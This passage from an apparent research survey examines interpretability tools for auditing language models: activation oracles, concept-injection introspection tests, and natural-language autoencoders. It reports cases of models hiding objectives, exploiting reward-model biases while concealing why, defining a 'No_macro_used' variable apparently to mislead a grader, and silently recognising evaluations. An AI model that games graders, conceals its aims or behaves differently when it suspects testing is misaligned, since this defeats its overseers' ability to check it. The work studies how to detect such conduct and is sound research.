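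| Number the oracle writes, from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" among five labels | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Probability of the written answer | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the chosen word when the oracle scores all 20 candidates | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

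The confidence score that an oracle writes doesn't help predict whether it is right. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B gave higher scores on average when it was wrong. The probabilities they assigned to five fixed labels in answer to the same question were somewhat useful for predicting errors. The oracles therefore have some internal signal of uncertainty that their written scores don't reflect.

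Scoring all 20 candidates worked best and also raised accuracy. When the oracles wrote freely, 98–100% of their wrong answers were not among the candidates. They often wrote "secret" or "password", sometimes copying a word from the question. In about a third to a half of these cases, the same oracle picked the right word when it had to choose from the list.

An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no such list of candidates. If the auditor had one, the method would always select a candidate, even when none was right. The list in this experiment always included the right word, so the results don't show how confident an oracle would be if it were missing.

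For free-form answers, Torrielli and colleagues recommend measuring agreement among several sampled answers. The best amount of sampling randomness differs between oracles, but five secret words with known answers were enough to set it. Ranking answers by the probability the oracle gave them worked about as well on most oracles and needs only one sample, but the probability requires more known answers to calibrate well.

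Bauer and colleagues filtered answers by agreement between samples on a similar task. A single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases remained. For every 100 questions, this filter would give an auditor about 18 right answers and one wrong one, but it would discard more than half of the right answers.

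Disagreement between samples is the best-supported warning sign for oracles, but it works only when wrong answers vary. Wrong guesses at a secret word may vary, but an oracle that always explains refusals by ethical concern would give consistent answers whether or not the explanation was true. All four oracles also shared a basic training recipe, so the results may not carry over to oracles trained differently.

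### From errors about the text to errors about the model

Auditors mostly want to know about the claims that these checks don't cover. Denamganaï quotes a 2026 evaluation, which concludes that if most of the claims researchers can check are false, they should have little confidence in the ones they can't check. This inference is reasonable for NLAs because the same verbalizer produces both kinds of claim.

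The error rate may still differ between claims about the model's process and claims about details of the text. Process claims could be more reliable, because an activation that lacks a name from early in the text might still contain clear information about what the model will do next. They could also be less reliable, because few of the training methods reward them for being true and a plausible story about a model's motives is easy to write.

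Bazzani and Mossing's results suggest that NLA descriptions can become more accurate about the text without becoming more accurate about what caused the model's answer. They used the descriptions to classify whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and checked this by removing the hint and running the model again. Their changes to the NLA made claims about the text more accurate but did not improve this classification. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

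In another test, Qwen3-8B invented information because a tool it needed was broken, and a judge looked for signs in the descriptions that the model knew the information was false. The judge found such signs in only about 1% of descriptions when the model had not invented anything. An NLA can therefore get many details of a text wrong and still rarely raise a particular kind of false alarm. When the signs do appear, they don't prove that the model knew, because the verbalizer could have inferred the invention from the conversation.

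The high error rates for input claims are a good reason to start with low confidence in process claims, but they don't show how often process claims are false. To judge a description that mentions deception, an auditor needs to know how often the same NLA mentions deception in similar transcripts where the model is not being deceptive. Measuring that rate requires cases where researchers already know what the model represents.

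## Tests on states planted by the experimenter

Researchers can test reports of a model's internal states by planting a state whose content they know and keeping that content out of the visible text. They then ask for a report and count how often it names the planted content. They also count false alarms, meaning reports of a planted state in runs that have none. Without that count, a model that always answered "yes" would appear to detect every planted state.

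Researchers plant states in two main ways. In concept injection, they add a vector to a model's activations while it runs, and usually ask the model itself what it notices. In fine-tuning, they train the model to keep a secret or pursue a hidden aim, and usually ask a verbalizer to describe the model's activations. Self-reports are relevant to verbalizers too, because a verbalizer typically starts as a copy of the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute the readable output of NLAs partly to models' existing ability to put their activations into words.

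### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions that a model's description of its own state must meet to count as introspective:

1. Accuracy: the description is true of the state.
2. Grounding: the description depends causally on the state. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training.
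3. Internality: the state influences the description inside the model, not through text the model has already written. A model that rereads its own strange replies and concludes that someone has jailbroken it fails this condition.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model registers a fact about its state before putting it into words.

The fourth condition excludes cases like the following. A researcher asks a model what it is thinking about and stimulates it so that it tends to write "love". The model begins with the usual "I am thinking about", and the stimulation supplies the last word. The sentence is accurate and grounded, but the model may not have recognized anything about itself until it finished writing. Lindsey's experiments don't test this condition directly. Lindsey asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought, because answering "yes" requires a step beyond writing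 the word.

A verbalizer doesn't need to meet the fourth condition, since it is meant to translate a state directly into words. An auditor mainly needs the verbalizer's descriptions to be accurate and grounded. Internality still matters in a modified form, because a verbalizer can also continue from its own earlier words, as SelfIE's descriptions of Mount Everest showed.

### Reporting an injected concept

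Lindsey tested nine Claude models on 50 randomly chosen words, such as "dust", "poetry" and "algorithms". The vector for each word was

v(word) = activation after "Tell me about [word]" − average activation after the same request with other words

Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into it, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, he added a multiple of v to the activations at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply. Another Claude model counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injection before the concept's name appeared.

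The requirement about order enforces internality by excluding cases where the model could have detected the injection from its own reply. In one failed trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its normal mental state, and then changed its answer. It could have noticed the injection by reading the word it had just written.

At the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the best strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. That result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A correct report is therefore good evidence of an injection under these conditions, while the lack of one means little. If half of all trials contain an injection, a trial without a correct report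 still has about a 44% chance of containing one:

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44

The model usually failed to detect weak injections, and very strong ones dominated its reply. After a strong injection of "dust", for example, it wrote about a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. Sometimes the model denied an injection that was plainly affecting it, as when it ended a denial with "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed" after an injection of "ocean".

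An injection might also make the model more likely to answer "yes" to anything. Lindsey therefore injected the same concepts before unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Random vectors had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at four times the best strength, and even then the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

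Alternatively, the injection may push the model to discuss the concept, and claiming to detect a thought may be the easiest way to do so. Lindsey tested this with a prompt that let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The model still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials.

The prompt had to explain the experiment, though. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested the model had recognized the concept. Training also matters, since no tested model that had only been pretrained did better than its own false-alarm rate.

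A correct report of an injected concept doesn't validate the rest of the reply. After an injection of "constellations", Opus 4.1 named the concept but also described Orion and the Big Dipper appearing vividly in its processing. The experiment can confirm only the detection and the concept, and Lindsey warns that the other details may be confabulated.

In one experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as Opus 4.1's reply. Without explaining the experiment or mentioning injections, Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to write that. It called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations. Such a report can still mislead, because here the model claimed an intention that the experimenter had supplied.

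### Detecting that something changed without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. The ranges below cover the layers they tested, and the detection and naming rates exclude incoherent replies.

| Result | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection | 4–54% | 4–32% |
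| Named the right concept | 1–14% | 1–13% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 75% | 21% |

Both models detected injections far more often than they identified the injected concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the concept was. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly without identifying its content, then guess. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who sense that something has influenced them and invent a plausible cause.

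The clean control runs did not rule out a bias towards "yes", because the bias might appear only during an injection. Lederman and Mahowald therefore injected concepts and asked questions whose correct answer was still no. Qwen showed little bias on plain factual questions but a good deal on questions worded like the original one. At many layers, it was as likely to report that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. With a strong injection at layer 30, it answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

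At some layers, including layer 30, Qwen reported its own injections more often than it gave any of these false answers. The effect therefore remains at those layers, but the headline detection rates overstate it. Lederman and Mahowald also revised their earlier reading of the question about another model, which suggests that such controls are hard to interpret.

Tests of whether a model can name the injected concept need a separate control, because an injection that continues during the reply makes the model more likely to write the concept's name whether or not it detects the injection. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped injecting at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected injections almost as often as before. But at layers 50 to 90 it mentioned the concept much less often, so many of the correct names at those layers had probably come from injecting during the reply.

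This explanation doesn't cover every layer. From layer 20 to layer 40, stopping the injection early made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. These layers include the ones where detection best survived the yes-bias controls. Qwen named fewer concepts correctly at some of these layers to begin with, about 6% at layer 35, so a drop would have been harder to see.

Two further results suggest that detecting a planted concept and naming it are partly separate abilities. Putting the concept's name into the conversation beforehand raised the rate of correct naming by up to 18 percentage points in Qwen and the rate of detection by up to 11. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's replies, while correct names appeared after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

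Neither result rules out that detection sometimes involves the concept's content. A model might identify the concept on some trials and detect only a disturbance on others, answering "apple" by default. The wrong guesses come from trials where identification failed, so they can't show how identification works when it succeeds.

### Removing the injection before asking

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who removed the injection before asking about it, also tested whether Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could identify the injected concept from a numbered list of nine. With the most favourable prompt, the probabilities near the last layer pointed to the correct concept 99.9% of the time for "programming", 89% for "death" and 86% for "truth", but never for "cats" or "bread".

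They measured the overall result as mutual information, which is zero if the model's choice is unrelated to the injected concept and reaches its maximum of log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, if the model always identifies the concept. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits, roughly as much as narrowing nine options down to three. This would be hard to explain if the signal carried no content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a lingering vector may make a related answer more probable without the model recognizing anything about its own state.

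That objection matters less to an auditor than to someone studying whether models introspect, because an auditor can learn something from any answer that depends on the earlier state.

The yes-bias controls again gave mixed results. Injections changed the answers to clear factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, and random vectors hardly affected answers to the question about injection. But on questions with a common misconception, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injections raised the probability of "yes" by up to 26 points. With some prompts, these answers shifted more than answers to the question about injection did. The model also detected injections about as well when the prompt wrongly said that researchers had changed its weights, so it apparently couldn't distinguish the two kinds of change.

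### Asking where the injection was

A general tendency to answer "yes" can't help a model locate an injection. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, gave three small open models a prompt with ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of the tokens or at none. The model had to answer with that token's label or with "none". Only the first token of the answer counted, so the model couldn't use its own reply as evidence.

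| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time. The figures average over six sets of labels, which hides some poor results. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama answered "none" in only 13% of runs without an injection. Zou and colleagues also kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so accuracy for an arbitrary concept would probably be lower.

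Even so, the models clearly had access to information about the injections. Accuracy fell below chance when the researchers injected random vectors of the same length, and it stayed low when they wrote the concept's name at a position instead of injecting it. Zou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hahami and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. In that study's yes-or-no test, the effect was partly just a higher probability of "yes", but this did not explain the results of a harder version with ten sentences.

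Zou and colleagues then traced how the models produced their answers. Each attention step consists of many heads, which copy different information from earlier positions. The researchers replaced the outputs of selected heads with those from another run and saw how the answer changed. Thirty-two heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, influenced whether the model reported a position at all. One or two heads in a later layer, which they call router heads, influenced which position it named.

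In one test, the gate heads' outputs came from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs came from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position 38–40% of the time and the gate heads' position only 3–5%. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run without an injection, the models answered "none" much more often, even though the router heads still supplied a location. A model can therefore carry information about a change and still answer "none", which is another reason to give little weight to that answer.

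A location test doesn't require the model to know what the concept was, so these results are compatible with Lederman and Mahowald's account. *Can LLMs Introspect?* raises a further doubt about what the models detect. Some of its trials injected no concept and instead used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with one. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

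That paper concludes that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual. A simple rule could do the same by printing "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's length passes a threshold, and nobody would call that self-monitoring. Zou and colleagues answer that detecting an anomaly can meet Lindsey's criteria if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change.

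This dispute is partly about how to use the word "introspection". The prompt about an obsession presumably did put the model into an unusual state, so a "yes" had some basis when the only other choice was "no". But an answer that indicates only that something is unusual is of little use to someone who wants to know what a model is representing.

### Secret words

Fine-tuning lets the model form its own representation of what it learns, whereas in an injection the researcher chooses the vector. In PersonaQA, the target models learned invented biographies this way. The best-known example is the 20 Taboo models, versions of Gemma-2-9B that each hint at one secret word, such as "gold" or "moon". The word doesn't appear in the training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints.

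Karvonen and colleagues took activations from prompts that asked these models for their secret word but did not contain it, and asked an activation oracle to name the word. It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle was trained only on the original Gemma, so it could not have learned each version's secret word in training. The result is therefore better evidence of direct access than a test on familiar facts, even though most answers were wrong. Oracles in later studies named the word more often.

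They also tested models that had learned the user's gender but denied knowing it, and models that followed encoded instructions hidden in the prompt. On the encoded instructions, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle could in principle have recovered the encoded text from the activations and decoded it itself, so success on this task is weaker evidence that it read the target's own interpretation.

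An auditor can sometimes get the same information without using activations. The best such method was to have the model continue a user's message that began with words like "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three kinds of secret.

Secrets planted by fine-tuning may also be unusually easy to read. Training on a narrow task can leave a strong trace in a model's activations, even on unrelated text. The training data for the Taboo and gender models was 90% ordinary chat to reduce this effect. But a model trained to hint at "moon" probably still represents the word more persistently than most models represent a concept that comes up briefly.

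In another test, Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's activations on the same prompt. Subtracting removes much of what both models represent about the text, leaving mainly the effects of fine-tuning. The oracle could identify that a model had been trained on risky financial advice even though the prompt was unrelated to finance. It did about as well as interpretability methods designed for this purpose.

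### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a task closer to a real audit. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit the errors of reward models, the models that score answers during training. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why.

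The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not know about the earlier research on this model. To succeed, it had to discover that the model knew its odd behaviour exploited documented errors in reward models. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and read NLA descriptions of the activations across the reply. Some described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias, most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn.

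Agents with an NLA could find this root cause without access to any of the target's training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the general idea of reward-model bias. But the NLA did not significantly increase the number of biases the agents found. When agents could search only the early training documents, they quickly found the Oxford study by searching for "reward model", and the NLA gave them no further benefit.

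The verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, not of an ordinary Haiku, so its weights already contained the invented study before NLA training, which used only generic text. This origin helps it read the activations, because it shares the target's representations and, unlike the verbalizers in PersonaQA's fantasy version, already contains the names it needs.

The same choice makes it harder to tell where a description came from. A verbalizer that detects only a recipe and an odd ingredient might mention the Oxford study from memory, even if the target model was not representing the study at that moment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret their result as NLA training drawing out knowledge already in the audited model, which could be true whether the description came from the activation or from the verbalizer's memory.

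Whether the mention comes from the activations or from the verbalizer's memory hardly matters for finding the root cause. The verbalizer learned about the study only because the audited model had, so both sources reveal what the audited model had learned. The source matters a great deal for the claim that the model was thinking about reward-model bias while it wrote the recipe. To test that claim, a researcher could take activations from an ordinary Haiku answering the same request and give them to the same verbalizer. If its description still mentioned reward-model bias, the mention would be coming from the verbalizer's memory.

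Differences between layers provide some indirect evidence that the mentions of reward models did not come from the verbalizer's memory alone. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned specific biases but not reward models, and the earlier research had not found the reward-model feature at later layers. If memory alone were responsible, we would expect mentions of reward models at both layers. The evidence is not conclusive, because these NLAs were trained separately and may have learned to describe different things.

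Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew which layer to examine because others had already studied this model. Their main Claude NLAs use the later layer, and an auditor who did the same here would probably have missed the root cause.

### A label for unspoken recognition of a test

Each Taboo model, like the sycophantic Haiku, has one secret that stays the same in every conversation. A model's suspicion that it is being tested varies from prompt to prompt, so researchers need a label for each prompt. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to supply these labels.

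They began with about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained Qwen further to stop discussing evaluations or the symbol in its reasoning while still putting the symbol in its answer. Finally, they tested whether three kinds of tool could predict the symbol from activations saved before it appeared. All the tools came from the original Qwen, so none had learned what the symbol meant.

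One tool, the Jacobian Lens, estimates the words an activation points towards by replacing the remaining layers with an average linear approximation. The table gives AUCs for the best version of each tool just before the model began to reason. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
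| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench (cues of a test) | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers (cues of a test) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

No tool was reliable across all four sets. On BBH, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.97, so a high score there does not necessarily reflect recognition of a test. The original Qwen, with no oracle training, reached a median of 0.58 when the researchers chose its best version in the same way, so oracle training added little. Choosing the best version on the same prompts used for scoring also somewhat inflates all three tools' scores.

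The symbol is an imperfect label, which may explain some of the failures. The model added it to almost every answer on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but to only 5% of answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Donnelly and colleagues found that the symbol tended to appear where the original Qwen had remarked that a prompt looked like a test question, but not where it had suspected that someone was testing its intentions. An oracle that correctly detected such a suspicion would therefore often be scored as wrong.

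The model does associate the symbol with evaluation in general. When the system prompt stated that the conversation was an evaluation, the rate on HarmBench rose to 94%. When it stated the opposite, the rate fell below 1% on every set of prompts tested this way. But in simulated agent tasks the symbol stayed rare even when the model recognized that it was in an evaluation, so its absence doesn't prove that the model failed to recognize one.

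Timing could also lower the scores. If the model recognizes a test only halfway through its reasoning, an oracle that reads an earlier activation has nothing to find. Training the model not to mention that it recognizes a test may also have changed how it represents that recognition, while the tools were still suited to the original representation. The sycophancy audit avoided this mismatch by initializing the verbalizer from the audited model, with the drawback that the verbalizer then shared the model's knowledge.

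### From planted states to natural ones

A planted state can be easier to report than a natural one because it is stronger and competes with less other content. In ordinary use, a model is nearly always processing something else. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, injected concepts into six models that read both images and text. Only Gemma-3-27B identified concepts reliably, naming 35% of them when given a plain grey image. It raised 3 false alarms in 972 trials. When the image showed an unrelated object, the rate of correct reports fell to 3%.

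The strength of the injection also mattered. Gemma usually missed a vector one-tenth as long as the activation and did best at one-fifth. At two-fifths, it described the concept as visible in the image about half the time. Researchers can infer little about a natural state from success at one-fifth unless they know how that state's strength compares with the injection's.

A more basic problem for self-reports is that models may notice injected concepts because those concepts don't fit the context. The same mechanism may then not respond to a natural state, which usually does fit. For example, a model's suspicion that it is being tested fits the context when suspicious details in the prompt caused it. A model could therefore detect injected concepts at a high rate and still be unable to report its ordinary thoughts.

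This argument applies less to trained verbalizers, which don't depend on a state being unusual. They learn mostly from natural activations, so they might even describe a natural state better than an artificial vector. But a model may not be able to put all of its states into words. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other interpretability tools can find it.

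Researchers can make planted states more realistic by making them weaker, letting them compete with other content and having them arise only on some prompts. But when Claude Opus 4.6 seems to suspect that it is being tested, nobody planted the suspicion, so there is no known answer to check a description against. Researchers can only change the conditions that should strengthen or weaken the suspicion and see whether the descriptions change accordingly.

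## Tests by intervention and by predicting behaviour

A process claim implies something about what the model would have done in a different state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe one such claim from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The instructions for a coding task ruled out macros, but the model used one and defined a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value True. According to the NLA descriptions, the variable was meant to mislead a grader, although the model's output never mentioned a grader.

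Researchers can test that explanation by removing the representation of a grader from the model's activations and running the model again. If the explanation is right, the model should stop adding the variable. If the model was only following a habit of labelling its code, the removal should make no difference. The transcript can't distinguish the two cases because it is the same in both. Accurate reconstruction can't either, because a description can identify an activation without being right about its role. A less direct test than intervention is whether people or models who have read the description predict the target's behaviour better than those who haven't.

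### Steering with an edited description

A reconstructor turns any text into an activation, including text that a researcher has edited. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use this to change the target's state in a chosen way:

1. Save the target's activation h at one layer and token, and let the verbalizer describe it.
2. Edit the claim under test, along with any words that depend on it, and leave the rest alone.
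3. Give both versions to the reconstructor, which returns ĥ_orig and ĥ_edit.
4. Take the difference, Δ = ĥ_edit − ĥ_orig.
5. Run the target on the same text again, and at the same layer and token replace h with

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the two reconstructions are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Then Δ is (0.2, −0.2). With α = 0.5, the added vector has length 2.5 and the same direction as Δ, so it is about (1.77, −1.77), and h′ is about (4.77, 2.23).

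The formula keeps the direction of Δ and discards its length. If an edit barely changes the reconstruction, Δ may be mostly noise, but the formula still scales it to full strength. Šekrst and Geld therefore propose checking whether the edit changes the reconstruction before steering. If it doesn't, the auditor should mark the claim as unverified. If it does, the auditor can steer with Δ and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts. Many claims would probably fail the reconstruction check, since Dingeto found that the released Qwen NLA's reconstructions detectably depend on only a few per cent of specific claims.

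### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

For the couplet about the carrot, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and the steering worked about half the time. At steering strengths of 0.5 or more, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped ending the second line with "rabbit", but some of the new endings were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

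They also replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction. This had no effect on Opus 4.6 but consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where they could use the layer in which earlier research had found the rhyme plan. The Opus NLA may read a layer where the plan has less influence on the output.

The experiment shows that the edited description can control the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the original description was right about the plan. The edited text contains the word "mouse", so the vector may simply make "mouse" more likely, regardless of any plan. This could happen even if the verbalizer had only inferred "rabbit" from the first line. A useful control would be to apply the same vector at a token whose description mentions no rhyme. Equal success there would suggest that the effect depends little on the plan at the line break.

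### From "reward" to "penalty"

A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that gave a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The NLA descriptions did mention the reward and suggested that the model was still considering both odd and even answers.

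Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of one token, the formula's closing bracket. They averaged the difference vectors from five descriptions and added the result at that token only. They repeated this ten times with new descriptions. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

This is better evidence for a process claim because the edit doesn't contain the new answer. A vector that only promoted the words in the edited text would make the model more likely to write "penalty", not 37. The edited token also comes before the user's request, so the model had to combine the changed information with the request at later tokens.

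However, the vector may have produced odd numbers merely by erasing the reward, rather than turning it into a penalty, because the model gives an odd number whenever it has no reason to do otherwise. That would still support the claim that the reward influenced the answer, but not the claim that the model now took even numbers to be penalized. Reversing the set-up could distinguish these explanations. If the formula penalized even numbers and the user again asked for an odd one, erasing the penalty would leave the answer odd, whereas turning it into a reward should make the model give an even number.

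Šekrst and Geld object instead that the vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers lose points. They accept that the state is causally connected to the choice but deny that the experiment shows that it is a belief, since a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain answers would have the same effect. This distinction matters little to an auditor who only wants to know whether the reward affected the answer.

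The result is also fragile. The share of even answers depends strongly on the size of the reward in the formula, and the behaviour did not replicate when the researchers used Anthropic's public interface.

### A vector from another problem

Random vectors are an easy control to beat, because a push in an arbitrary direction often has no effect on a model. In Lindsey's injection experiments, random vectors had to be much longer than concept vectors to have any effect. The experiments with Gemma-3-27B on competition maths problems used a harder control.

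In one of their best cases, Gemma had answered a problem with 561, the smallest Carmichael number. They edited the description to concern powers of two with composite neighbours, which the problem asked about. When they steered with the difference, Gemma answered correctly. On its own, this looks like good evidence that the description contained the cause of the mistake.

They then tried the method on 65 problems whose descriptions seemed to contain a correctable mistake. Steering on the described mistake corrected 11 answers, and steering with the vector from another problem, chosen at random, corrected 10. The vectors mostly pointed in different directions, so they don't seem to share a component that generally makes the model reconsider. Disturbing the activation just before the answer was apparently enough to correct some wrong answers.

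Vectors from other problems are a demanding control because they are also differences between two plausible descriptions. The reward experiment had no such control, though it could have used an edit to an unrelated claim in the same description. Until someone tries that, the advantage over random vectors probably overstates how much the effect depended on the word "penalty".

### Measuring suspicion of a test

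No single output reveals that a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that ought to make Opus 4.6 more or less suspicious and checked whether the descriptions changed too. In one test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and didn't mention a test, but an NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

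For each transcript, the researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had a grader check their descriptions for awareness of an evaluation. They counted the transcript as showing awareness if at least one description indicated it. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

| Manipulation | Material | Change in the NLA measure |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing tests with real use | 16 evaluations, of which 7 tested alignment and 9 capabilities, plus real conversations | Above 5% on 10 evaluations; 4% on real coding sessions |
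| Steering towards or away from awareness | 6 evaluations | Rose and fell as expected on all 6 |
| Rewriting prompts to be more realistic | 11 evaluations | Equal or lower on all 11, though several differences were within noise |

The real conversations included ordinary use of Claude, coding sessions, and requests that Anthropic's systems had flagged as harmful or as jailbreak attempts. The flagged requests are a useful control because they resemble the unpleasant scenarios in alignment tests. The 4% for coding sessions is two transcripts out of 50, and in both the user was designing an evaluation. In seven of the ten evaluations above 5%, the model voiced no suspicion in any transcript.

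Counting a transcript as aware after a single hit makes the measure sensitive to rare errors. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,250 descriptions would flag about 4% of transcripts. The researchers call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the measure only to compare conditions. A figure of 20% is the share of transcripts with at least one hit, not the model's estimate of the chance that it is being tested.

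The measure can also be too low. The blackmail test was the only evaluation where the model's output stated suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and the NLA measure for that test was lower than the rate of stated suspicion. The suspicious remark was a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 random tokens could easily miss it. But sampling can't be the whole explanation, because descriptions of tokens right beside the remark also omitted the suspicion.

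The NLA may not help with smaller models. In *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?*, Bai tested the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on three benchmarks and found signs of evaluation awareness in under 5% of cases. Asking the model directly produced more reports of awareness.

### Suspicion or an artificial prompt

Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in Opus 4.6 tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they object that it need not be a belief about being tested. Tests tend to have contrived plots and standard formats, so a state that tracked only these features would respond to the manipulations in the same way.

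The study's examples give this objection some support. The grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, although a model can recognize a benchmark's format without concluding anything about its situation. The realism edits changed how artificial the prompts looked, so they can't distinguish between the two readings.

The researchers made the steering vector by comparing a prompt that announced a test with one that didn't. They added it at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the experiment resembles concept injection. It shows that the NLA can describe the idea of a test when someone adds it to the activations, but it doesn't show what the model represented without the vector.

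To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to change what the model believes about a prompt without changing the prompt. One way would be to train two copies of the model on invented documents, teaching one copy that a certain company name appears only in tests and the other that the name belongs to a real customer. The researcher would then give both copies the same naturally worded request from that company and use a verbalizer trained only on the original model to describe their activations.

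If the state is a belief about being tested, descriptions of the first copy should mention a test more often than descriptions of the second. If the state reflects only how artificial the prompt looks, descriptions of both copies should mention a test equally often, because the prompt is identical. The request must not contain words such as "evaluation", because the verbalizer could recover them from the text. The same experiment could also test the process claim that auditors care about most, by comparing how often the two copies misbehave.

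### Predictions need a baseline

Readers often use a description to predict what the model will write. Bai collected NLA descriptions of prompts such as "Write a short story about a lighthouse keeper" and had a language model extract predictions from them, leaving out any that only restated the prompt. Of the predictions kept, 60.8% matched the story that Qwen2.5-7B went on to write. That figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, because a reader could make many correct guesses from the prompt alone. Most stories about a lighthouse keeper would fit guesses such as a storm or a lonely keeper.

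Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, made this comparison on a large scale. They built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which looks for odd behaviour in ordinary use and finds out by experiment what causes it:

1. The target model answers thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. An investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
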